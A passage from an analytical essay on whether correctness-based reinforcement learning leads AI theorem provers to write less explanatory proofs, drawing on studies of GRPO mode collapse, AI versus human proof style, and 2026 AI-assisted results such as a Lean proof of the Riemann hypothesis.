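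*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves that this feedback occurs whenever training follows the ordinary gradient of a softmax policy's expected reward. The natural gradient is a counterexample to the paper's conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation method. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than the logits. In the toy case it changes each logit by r − average reward, without multiplying by p. Both proofs' logits rise by 0.4, so the lead stays at exactly 5:1.

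The last row uses a different objective, which *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares with policy gradient in a similar toy problem. The model learns to imitate one copy of each accepted proof, however often it found that proof. The rarer proof then becomes as common as the other. The reward is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't itself disfavour proofs that explain. Combined with policy gradient, though, it can amplify a tendency the prover already has.

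A real prover writes a proof piece by piece, using the same parameters for every theorem, instead of having a separate logit for each proof. The toy calculation therefore shows a tendency but can't predict its size.

### Learning from groups of attempts

Many provers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method. The model makes a group of attempts at each theorem. The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and limits how far any probability can move in one update.

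Suppose the toy prover makes ten attempts and produces one explanatory proof, five brute-force proofs and four failures. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each accepted proof of either kind scores about 0.82, and each failure about −1.22. The five brute-force proofs together therefore have five times as much weight in the model's update as the one explanatory proof. If all ten attempts succeed, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

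About a third of such groups would contain no explanatory proof. If the probability of an explanatory proof fell to one in a thousand, a group of 32 attempts would include one only about 3% of the time. Lochab and colleagues point out that a solution this rare is unlikely to recover, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the model produces. In their controlled experiment, correct outputs started out equally likely, but training settled on whichever one happened to come up more often. If a model started out equally likely to produce either kind of proof, training could therefore settle on the explanatory one by chance.

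He and colleagues tested GRPO on Lean proofs, using 9,600 theorems and 32 attempts at each. The trained prover solved more held-out theorems than the original when each had up to 16 tries, but fewer when each had hundreds. Training tended to raise the probability of accepted proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. They think the optimizer is probably the cause, since GRPO's objective doesn't itself favour likely proofs.

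They then reduced the reward for accepted proofs that were already likely under the model, and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. With these changes the prover solved 8,023 of the training theorems, against 7,860 with standard GRPO. This is good evidence that training can neglect rare proofs, but nobody checked whether the rare proofs explained more. A proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so some proofs may have been rare just because they were long.

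d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, looked for the same effect outside Lean. They used five kinds of task with several correct solutions, including graph colouring, Python programming and algebra. Training reduced the variety of one model's correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in 1,024 attempts at the harder problems, but eight attempts at the same graph gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. They had no version of GPT-5.6 Sol from before its training, so that result doesn't show what caused the repetition.

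They also reversed the effect by storing one example of each correct solution and having the model practise them all equally. Both accuracy and variety improved. As in the last row of the table, the model practised a correct solution even if it was rare.

There is good evidence that the third premise holds for common training methods, but it does not follow from the reward alone. Developers who want to keep rare proofs have several ways to do so.

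### Whether easy proofs explain less

Macbeth gives a proof that is easy to read but hard to find. The problem, from the 1983 Olympiad, is to show that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

The proof begins with the expression

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)².

No term can be negative, because squares are never negative and any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Multiplying everything out gives twice the left-hand side of the inequality, so the left-hand side can't be negative either.

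Anyone who knows school algebra can check this, but hardly anyone would guess the expression. In Lean, the proof takes a few steps, each calling a standard algorithm for a clearly defined job. Macbeth describes this style as "hard to write but easy to read", and had seen it in few AI-generated proofs. A correctness reward gives a prover no extra credit for finding such a proof if a clumsier one also works.

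A proof that is easy to read can still fail to explain. A reader of this one may well wonder where the expression came from. On Avigad's account, the reader would also need to be able to use the argument, for example by adapting it to another inequality, for the proof to count as explaining.

In other cases the easiest proof is also explanatory. Brute force works for the calculator theorem because there are only 16 numbers to check. Suppose the theorem were instead that 37 divides 111111a + 12210d for all whole numbers a and d. A prover could no longer check every case, and the obvious approach would be to take out the factor 1221, which is the idea behind the explanatory proof. But a tactic for linear arithmetic could still prove this in one line without showing the factor.

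The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that ease and explanation are never related. How they are related depends on the theorem and the tools available. More powerful tactics make brute force easier, but they can also automate routine algebra that would otherwise hide the main idea.

### Habits learned from human proofs

If training amplifies a prover's existing habits, it should also amplify a habit of explaining. If the toy prover started with probability 0.5 for the explanatory proof and 0.1 for brute force, the same policy-gradient step would raise the ratio between them from 5:1 to about 5.9:1. A prover might start out favouring explanatory proofs, because language models learn from textbooks and papers that were often written to explain.

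How much explanation a prover learns to give depends on what its developers trained it on. Ju and Dong report that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 was trained on data that included a prose proof before the Lean code and comments within it. AlphaProof was trained first on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and then on 300,000 examples of a tactic applied at a particular point in a proof. It then practised on 80 million statements that another model had translated into Lean. Since its output is a series of tactics, it has few chances to reproduce the explanations found in textbooks.

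Macbeth suggests that AI-generated proofs rarely use the easy-to-read style partly because it is rare in the human-written Lean code that models are trained on. One useful tactic, `polyrith`, replaces itself in the code with the result it finds, so the training data may contain no examples of its use.

Developers can try to protect the original habits with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under such a penalty keeps some chance of producing every output the starting model could produce. This policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The two accepted proofs in the toy example have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities would still be 5:1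 at this optimum.

In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum, and developers sometimes leave the penalty out. He et al. found that a stronger penalty helped prevent a decline when the prover had many attempts, but did not produce much improvement by itself.

An explanatory style can also become rarer even if the ratio of non-explanatory to explanatory proofs among those accepted never changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that optimisation makes a trait more common if it is already more common among a model's high-reward outputs than among its outputs in general. Suppose that every failure in the toy example was an attempt at an explanatory proof. Half of the prover's attempts would then be in the explanatory style before training. If training eliminated the failures and kept the 5:1 ratio, only a sixth would be afterwards.

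Correctness training can discourage explanation if ambitious, readable proofs fail more often than routine calculations. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes a model that never starts on a valid approach from one that starts but can't finish. If a prover has stopped explaining, the first problem would call for more varied attempts, and the second for more practice at finishing proofs.

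### Ideas that solve many problems

A correctness reward might favour explanation more directly, because an idea that unifies many theorems should help a prover to prove them. Some systems are built to exploit this. LEGO-Prover stores the lemmas it has proved and generalises them for later use, for example by replacing a fixed number with a variable. Aristotle, another prover, drafts its proofs as sequences of lemmas. Gu and colleagues found that a prover improved slightly when trained on shortened proofs, which suggests that tidier proofs can help provers prove more theorems.

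In an ordinary training run, a general lemma takes longer to write than a narrow one and gets no extra reward on the theorem where it first appears. But training on many theorems adjusts the same model, so it favours widely applicable methods, because a method that works on thousands of theorems is reinforced each time.

A method can prove many theorems without explaining why they are true. Lange's example is the use of coordinates to prove theorems in geometry. A prover that learned geometry from a correctness reward might rely on coordinates because they work for so many theorems.

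Suppose a prover has to show that √2, √3, √12 and many other roots are irrational. Of the two proofs for √2, only the one from prime factorisation carries over directly to all of them. If the prover had to write out the argument, a correctness reward would therefore favour this proof, which Steiner considered more explanatory. But Mathlib already contains a general theorem about irrational roots. A prover could earn the full reward for each root by citing that theorem, and the reader would have to look up its proof to find out why the root is irrational.

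## How AI-generated proofs differ from human ones

A prover can show that √12 is irrational by citing a general theorem or by arguing from more basic facts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, counted how often each approach appears in AI-generated proofs and in a human text, Euclid's *Elements*. In this Greek work from around 300 BC, 465 theorems, called propositions, build on one another and on a short list of starting points.

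### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Euclid's starting points are 132 definitions, five postulates (assumptions about geometry) and five common notions (general rules, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other). For each proposition, Li and colleagues gave a language model the statement and a list of the starting points and earlier propositions it could cite. They asked for a proof in prose and a list of every item the proof used. Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra proved them once each. The prompts left out Euclid's proofs, though the models' pretraining had probably included them. The researchers compared the models' proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation, which records the earlier results that each proof relies on.

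They compared citation lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites Propositions 1.4, 1.5 and 1.8, and another cites 1.4, 1.8 and two definitions, they share two items out of five, so their similarity is 0.4. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

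The average similarity was about 0.68 between two Opus runs, but only about 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath's text. Part of that gap reflects Opus's consistency from run to run. Overall, proofs by different models were also more alike than AI and human proofs were. But the study had only one human text. Two mathematicians who reproved Euclid separately might also score about 0.37 against each other, in which case a low score would not be a sign of AI.

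The models also differed from Heath in what they cited. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. When the models cited earlier propositions, these tended to come from further back in the book. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

| Proofs | Average length in words | Citations to starting points | Proofs that take a different route from Heath's |
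|---|---|---|---|
| Heath's text | 314 | 13% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 48% | 35% |

On average, the models cite more theorems and more starting points per proof than Heath does, even though theorems make up a smaller percentage of their citations. Heath's text has 1,889 citations, or about four per proof, while Opus averages nearly eight. Heath cites about 3.5 earlier propositions and 0.5 starting points per proof, and Opus cites about 4.6 earlier propositions and 3.1 starting points.

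The last column of the table comes from an AI judge that compared each proof with Heath's. In 68% of the Opus proofs, it found the same line of argument with citations at a different level of detail. Two of the study's authors checked a sample of 18 proofs that the judge had classified as taking a different route and agreed with it on all of them, though they thought four were borderline.

Starting points made up 40% of Fable's citations, yet only 7% of its proofs took a different route from Euclid's. Much of the measured style therefore seems to depend on what is written down. Heath often leaves common notions unstated, whereas the prompt asked the models to list everything they used.

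Opus's routes diverged more from the human ones on harder material, differing in about 10% of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69% of those with the longest. Even when the routes differed, nearly half of the items that only the AI proof cited were ones Euclid's proof used indirectly, through the theorems it cited. In those cases the AI proof starts from earlier results in the same chain.

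Li and colleagues also tried to change the habit by telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems. This changed the similarity to Heath's citations by d = 0.047, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Moving the earlier theorems into a separate table had an effect of about 0.2, but 42% to 48% of the citations still went to starting points. Li and colleagues conclude that the habit is intrinsic to how the model constructs proofs. The result shows that the habit is hard to change by asking, at least in this model, but it doesn't show how the model acquired it.

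### Two proofs of Proposition 5.18

In one of the study's examples, the two citation lists have nothing in common. Proposition 5.18 states, in modern notation, that

if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d.

Since 2 : 3 = 4 : 6, it follows that 5 : 3 = 10 : 6. Today one would prove the general rule by adding 1 to both sides of a/b = c/d, but Euclid could not, because he didn't treat ratios as numbers.

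His proof is by contradiction and cites three earlier theorems. Suppose the second pair of ratios is unequal. Then (a + b) : b equals (c + d) : x for some x other than d. Take the case where x is smaller than d. Proposition 5.17 allows one to subtract, which gives a : b = (c + d − x) : x. Since a : b also equals c : d, Proposition 5.11 gives

(c + d − x) : x = c : d.

But c + d − x is greater than c, because x is smaller than d. By Proposition 5.14, x must then be greater than d, which is a contradiction. The case where x is greater than d fails in the same way.

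The AI proof goes back to Euclid's definition of equal ratios and checks it directly. By that definition, a : b = c : d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, comparing ma with nb gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing mc with nd. A direct check can start by comparing m(a + b) with nb for any m and n. If n is no greater than m, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, and m(c + d) is likewise greater than nd. If n is greater than m, subtracting mb from both sides leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. By assumption, this comparison gives the same result as comparing mc with (n − m)d. Adding md to both of these gives m(c + d) and nd, as required.

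Readers who know Proposition 5.17 can follow Euclid's proof quickly and see from it that 5.18 is the converse. But they have to reason about a quantity x that turns out not to exist. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos expected most proofs by contradiction to explain poorly for this reason. Euclid also assumes that some x has the required ratio, which none of the three theorems guarantees. The direct proof shows that the result holds because adding b and d only changes which multiples one compares. Readers can adapt it at once to (a + 2b) : b by replacing n − m with n − 2m.

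By most of the theories of explanation, the proof from the definition seems at least as good as Euclid's, but one example can't show that this is typical. Li and colleagues expect that long chains of basic facts will usually make a proof harder to read, but they did not test this on readers.

### Algebra in place of geometry

*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that human solutions rely more on symmetry, lines added to a diagram, and invariants (quantities that stay the same while other things change), while AI solutions rely more on algebra, coordinates and equations. The paper describes the overall differences as "clear but moderate", and they were largest in geometry.

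*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) grouped correct solutions by method. On average, 24% of the AI solutions matched no human solution, and 31% of the human solutions matched no AI solution. The unmatched geometry solutions often used coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers, and those in number theory often used obscure techniques from the research literature. The collection of human solutions was not exhaustive, so people could still be using some of the unmatched methods.

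A preference for coordinates matters more for explanation than a habit of citing definitions. Lange would expect AI systems' proofs to explain less if they use coordinates where a symmetry is available, as in his trapezoid example. But some theorems have no symmetry, so counting the methods a model used across many problems can't show how often it missed one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models recover far fewer distinct strategies than people do, particularly in geometry and number theory, even though their final answers are highly accurate. We would expect this if training concentrates on a few kinds of correct solution. But a collection of human solutions usually has many authors, so comparing it with a single model's solutions puts the model at a disadvantage.

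### Lean proofs in 2025

Complaints about AI-generated Lean proofs predate these studies. In a talk in April 2025, Macbeth compared Lean proofs from published AI papers with versions she had tidied by hand. Much of one proof, for a competition problem from 2001, was irrelevant to the result. She thought the model had not learned how much its tactics could do. These included `linarith`, which proves an inequality by adding up multiples of known ones, and `simp`, which simplifies expressions using a long list of rules. A prover that doesn't use their full strength will write many lines for steps that a single call could handle.

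One of her rewrites concerns an Olympiad problem from 1962, in which √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) is greater than 1/2 and one has to find the range of x. She organised the proof around a single intermediate fact,

√(x + 1) < 7/4 − 2x,

which comes from moving a root to the other side and squaring. A reader who sees this line can reconstruct most of the rest.

Another of her examples shows that a tidy proof need not explain. In a competition problem from 1987, x and y are whole numbers, possibly negative, with

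y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517,

and the task is to find 3x²y². Macbeth's version notes that y² can be at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then checks every case. Only 7 and −7 work, with x² = 4, so the answer is 588. This is short and clear, but like the check of 16 calculator numbers it leaves the answer looking arbitrary. One can also rewrite the equation as

(3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 = 3 × 13 × 13.

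Since 3x² + 1 is never a multiple of 3, it must be 1, 13 or 169, and only 13 gives whole numbers for both x and y. This version shows where the 7 comes from.

Macbeth picked her examples to criticise them, so they can't show how common the faults were. The best-known example of a very long proof came a few months later from ByteDance's Seed-Prover, whose Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 Olympiad has 4,357 lines. Gu and colleagues calculated that it has 16 times as many characters as the prose version. Formal proofs by people are also much longer than prose, so the language explains some of the extra length. It doesn't explain all of it, because Gu and colleagues' simplifying program cut three of Seed-Prover's four Olympiad proofs by more than half.

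### Intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs

Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (October 2026) is a larger study of Lean proofs. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-generated mathematics and compared their proof terms with those in Mathlib and in two research projects that people had formalised.

An intermediate claim is a statement that a proof establishes on the way to its conclusion. One can always remove such a claim by copying its proof to each place that uses it. If the claim's proof has ten steps and the main proof uses it three times, stating it once saves about 20 steps. If the main proof uses it only once, stating it saves nothing and makes the proof term slightly larger.

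Among proofs of at least ten steps, 40% of OpenAI's were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's and 26% of those from the human research projects. OpenAI's proofs also achieved only 31% of the space saving possible from proving repeated pieces once and reusing them, compared with 73% for Mathlib and 61% for the research projects. Part of that gap came from tactics that generate repetitive proof terms, which no author can tidy. In proofs that called no such tactics, the figures were 55% for OpenAI, 86% for Mathlib and 82% for the research projects.

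These results are solid evidence that OpenAI's proofs have a different structure, but it's less clear that the difference is bad for readers. Nearly all the extra size comes from claims that a proof uses exactly once. Such a claim shows the reader what is true at that stage, which Lean proofs often leave unclear. Even in Mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used exactly once. A proof with none of them would score well on Aryal's measure but could still be very hard to follow.

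Mathlib is a demanding standard because its contributors review and shorten one another's proofs before accepting them. The typical theorem took 18.5 steps in Mathlib, 27 in OpenAI's projects and 29 in the human research projects. The research projects also had about as many unused claims as OpenAI's did. By these two measures, OpenAI's proofs were no more bloated than the Lean code people write when they are trying to finish a particular result. However, the human research sample was small, with 11 parts from two projects.

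### What expert referees found

Mathematicians have also refereed AI-generated prose proofs of new results. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. In its second round, four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three experts refereed each solution, and at least one system solved seven of the problems.

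The referees repeatedly found that the solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments" without giving them, or cited papers that did not contain the result. These gaps weaken the explanation because the hardest step often contains the main idea. They can also hide mistakes, so some of these faults were failures of correctness too. The organisers told referees not to rate a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions", however badly written it was, so a passing grade is weak evidence that a solution explains its argument well.

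The next round, in October 2026, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses had negative average scores for exposition. This is good evidence that a system can be very good at solving problems and still write poorly. It is weaker evidence that AI proofs differ from human ones, because the referees did not grade the human solutions on the same scale.

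Some of the AI solutions impressed the referees. In the June round, one system solved a problem about randomly driven equations with a new approach that differed from the human solution. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's earlier proof of a related theorem. Several solutions to that problem copied the earlier paper's terms and even its labels without citing it. Any explanatory value in those solutions may have come largely from a human author.

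Tao likewise complains that AI-generated writing dwells on trivialities and passes quickly over the most interesting parts of an argument, or even obscures them. He adds that a proof can be too smooth, because people usually leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can see from these where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao struggled through difficult papers by Jean Bourgain and in time learned how Bourgain thought. So human proofs aren't always clearer on a first reading, and a proof that is easier to read may teach less.

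### Isolating the effect of the reward

None of these comparisons shows that a correctness reward caused the differences. Companies train general-purpose models on many kinds of data and with several kinds of reward, so the Euclid study can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues suggest that models may treat every available result as equally worth citing, while people cite established theorems to save effort. Macbeth points to gaps in the training data. Gu and colleagues blame the reward, but they did not compare provers trained with different rewards.

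Aryal notes that more than a third of the proofs found in 2021 by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's. That prover was trained on existing proofs, without a reward for correctness. Provers have since changed in many other ways, so the contrast with later ones is only weak evidence that the reward affects proof length.

A proper test would take identical copies of a language model that can already write some correct Lean proofs and train each copy differently on the same theorems.

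| Version | Further training |
|---|---|
| Starting | None |
| Correctness | GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a failure |
| Explanation | GRPO, with extra reward for accepted proofs that mathematicians judge to explain well |
| Imitation | Practice on one copy of each different accepted proof, however often the model found it |

The researchers would need to train each version several times, because chance can determine which kind of proof a model ends up producing. They would then test all the versions on new theorems that have both a known explanatory proof and a known brute-force one. They should compare proofs only of theorems that every version can prove, or the trained provers might look worse because they had also solved harder problems. Mathematicians would judge pairs of proofs of the same theorem without knowing which version or person wrote each one.

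If the correctness version's proofs explained less than the starting version's, training would be the cause. If the explanation version showed no such decline, the choice of reward would be responsible, since both versions were trained by the same method. The imitation version would show whether a correctness signal also reduces explanation without GRPO. If the starting version's proofs already explained much less well than people's proofs do, at least part of the cause would be earlier, perhaps the Lean code the model learned from.

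DeepSeek has released versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from before and after its reinforcement learning. Mathematicians could start by comparing these versions' proofs of the same theorems, which wouldn't require training a model.

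## Results of 2026 that were verified before they were understood

People who study a proof that explains nothing may still find one that does. In 2023 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described a hypothetical proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a million lines of formal code long, as a "nightmare", and Macbeth quoted him in her 2025 talk. The proof that arrived in November 2026 had 17 million lines. What mathematicians did with it over the next two weeks is some of the best evidence on whether such proofs stay unexplained.

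### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive and no comments. The archive proves both the original hypothesis and the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread along sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

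The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Yet three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from end to end. Alpöge had admitted that he had not mastered large parts of it.

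A prose version did exist. In his note, Alpöge said it was more than 250,000 pages long, and he thought it would be inappropriate to publish something so unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted the page count was a joke. The document was actually about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge had been trying to make it long, because "I can't produce anything readable anyway", and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

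### From code to a written proof

On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted two new Lean proofs of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The compact edition is roughly 230 times shorter than Alpöge's code, and six kernels had accepted it by the next day. People can safely cut and rearrange a formal proof because a computer can recheck every new version.

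The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so Sernau's team evidently did not think the shortest proof was the easiest to read. Neither edition had yet been much use to human readers. Fukui (2026) quotes the warning that came with the code, "No mathematician has read it through", in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians accept proofs.

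By November 22 Rubinstein had written a 265-page prose guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about primes, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, which it leaves unproved. Two days later three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, partly to produce a human-readable proof.

At the end of the month, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gave a full written proof of about 700 pages. It follows the order of Sernau's readable edition but relies only on published mathematics and never cites the Lean code. Liu used AI tools for drafting, reasoning and checking, and thanks a colleague for finding an error. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) appeared on December 2 with a much shorter derivation, which leaves out the proof of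 the hardest arithmetic estimate.

Within two weeks there was a complete argument in prose, though it is hard to tell how many people can explain it. Many want to, and hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 for a talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Where the one half comes from

The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Each zero adds a wave to the error in an estimate of a weighted sum over the primes up to x. A zero with real part 0.8 would add a wave that grows like x^0.8, faster than the √x growth from a zero with real part 1/2.

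*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two standard steps. The estimate bounds the error by roughly √x. The first standard step shows that no zero can have a real part above 1/2. A zero with real part 0.8, for example, would produce a wave growing like x^0.8, which would eventually exceed the bound. The second step uses a known symmetry to rule out zeros with real parts below 1/2, since a zero with real part 0.2 would have a partner with real part 0.8.

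The hard estimate derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting a root repeated M times as M roots. Suppose a polynomial of degree D has each of the N solutions as a root repeated M times. Then NM is at most D, so there are at most D/M solutions, and raising M improves this bound.

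Repeated roots have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating them, which was to use a chain of theta lifts whose length grows like √x. A theta lift turns a function with one group of symmetries into a function with another.

In Liu's version, the chain leads to an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity. Let m be the number of steps in the chain, and let R be the error in the prime sum, scaled so that the hypothesis requires R to be at most about 1/√x. Leaving out some smaller terms, the two bounds imply

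A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L,

where A is a very large number and L is a much smaller allowance for errors. The A's cancel, which leaves mR ≤ 4L, or R ≤ 4L/m. Since m is about √x, and L can be kept below any fixed power of x, R is small enough.

This outline partly explains the theorem, because a reader can vary the chain and see how the result changes, much as Steiner required. With only x^(1/3) steps, the same calculation would rule out only zeros with real part above 2/3. With x^(2/3) steps, it would rule out all zeros with real part above 1/3, which is impossible because many zeros have real part 1/2. So the allowance L must stop being small somewhere around √x steps. The reader needs the hundreds of pages of estimates to find out why L stays small until then.

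People have also begun to extend the method. On November 29, Liu and the company Axiom separately released proofs for the zeta functions of two families of larger number systems. Both used theta lifts and the same kind of determinant, but they got from one family to the other in quite different ways. Avigad counts adapting an argument to a related theorem as a sign of understanding, but when AI tools do some of the reasoning, it is hard to tell how much of that ability belongs to the people.

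### A partial result from the summer

In August 2026 a research version of Claude found a proof that more than 67.25% of the zeros have real part 1/2 and are simple (not repeated). Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman checked it. Three weeks later, a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics presented a shorter and conceptually simpler proof. The announcement described the original as intricate, with a main mechanism that "is not transparent".

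*Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a September paper by Lamzouri with a new proof that the proportion is more than two thirds, and an October paper by Knausgård that raises the figure to 67.35%. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis makes part of this work obsolete, since all the zeros in question are now known to have real part 1/2. But the hypothesis does not imply that the zeros are simple, so a clearer proof may still be useful.

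### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z" can all be true together. With n variables, each true or false, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, for some fixed number c greater than 1, every algorithm needs at least about cⁿ steps in the worst case, so some exponential growth is unavoidable.

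In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Lean checked the proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published another refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm without human input.

The result was probably easier to understand because it was an algorithm. Readers can first work out why its answers are right and then count its steps, and they can try it by hand on a short list of conditions. Computer scientists had also been looking for faster 3-SAT algorithms for decades, so many of them would have recognised the techniques that had nearly worked.

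A simpler proof may not answer every question the original raised. Someone who understands each step of the new algorithm might still want to know why so many experts believed such an algorithm could not exist, and whether the same idea works for other problems.

### A conjecture with its purpose already explained

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials in n variables, where each variable is 1 or −1. Suppose such a polynomial has low degree and its value always lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the value varies much from one input to another, then a single variable has a large influence on it. The lower bound on that influence depends on the degree and the amount of variation, but not on n.

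The fraction of variables equal to 1 is a polynomial of degree 1. When n is large, no single variable affects it much. The fraction also hardly varies, because it is close to 1/2 for nearly every input, so the conjecture doesn't apply and this isn't a counterexample.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed the conjecture because of what it would imply about quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. A classical algorithm can read the most influential variable, substitute its value, and repeat. After a moderate number of reads, the remaining polynomial is usually almost constant, so the classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's answer. On most inputs, therefore, the quantum algorithm cannot use exponentially fewer reads than the classical one.

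The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup's system, which runs an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

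Those experts already knew how the conjecture would explain the limits of quantum algorithms. They only needed to learn why an influential variable must exist, a question about polynomials that someone could study without knowing any quantum physics.

### A formal proof of an argument people already understood

Math Inc produced a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing. Unlike the other results in this section, her argument was one that mathematicians had understood for years before a computer checked it. In eight dimensions, the densest packing centres the spheres on the points of a regular grid, or lattice, called E₈. Its closest points are √2 apart, and it has one point per unit of volume.

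The proof that no other lattice does better starts with an arbitrary lattice whose points are at least √2 apart and whose volume per point is V. Viazovska constructed a function f with three properties: f and its Fourier transform, which breaks f into waves, both equal 1 at zero; the transform is never negative; and f(x) is never positive when x is at least √2 from zero.

Poisson summation, a standard identity, equates the sum of f over the lattice with 1/V times the sum of its transform over a related lattice. The first sum is at most 1, because f(0) is 1 and every other term is zero or negative. The second sum is at least 1, because its term at zero is 1 and no term is negative. So 1/V is at most 1, which means that no such lattice can have more points per unit of volume than E₈, which has exactly one. A similar argument covers packings that do not form a lattice.

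The argument also restricts what f can be. For E₈, V is 1, so both sums must equal 1, and f must be zero at every lattice point except the origin. Viazovska used special functions from number theory to construct a function with those zeros.

This prose argument explains well why E₈ is best. Math Inc's formal proof, in 200,000 lines of Lean, adds certainty, and although it is unreadable, readers lose little of the explanation by skipping it.

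### What made understanding quick or slow

The range of mathematics in a proof seems to matter at least as much as its length. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), says the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of it. An expert on 3-SAT or on polynomials is much more likely to know everything a new proof in that field requires. Torres also reports that Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to hold up but thought it would take years to distil its ideas.

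In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The comparison may fairly describe how Claude found the proof, but it doesn't settle whether people can learn from the result. People can state the idea of a chain of √x theta lifts in a sentence and try it on other problems, however many attempts Claude needed to find it.

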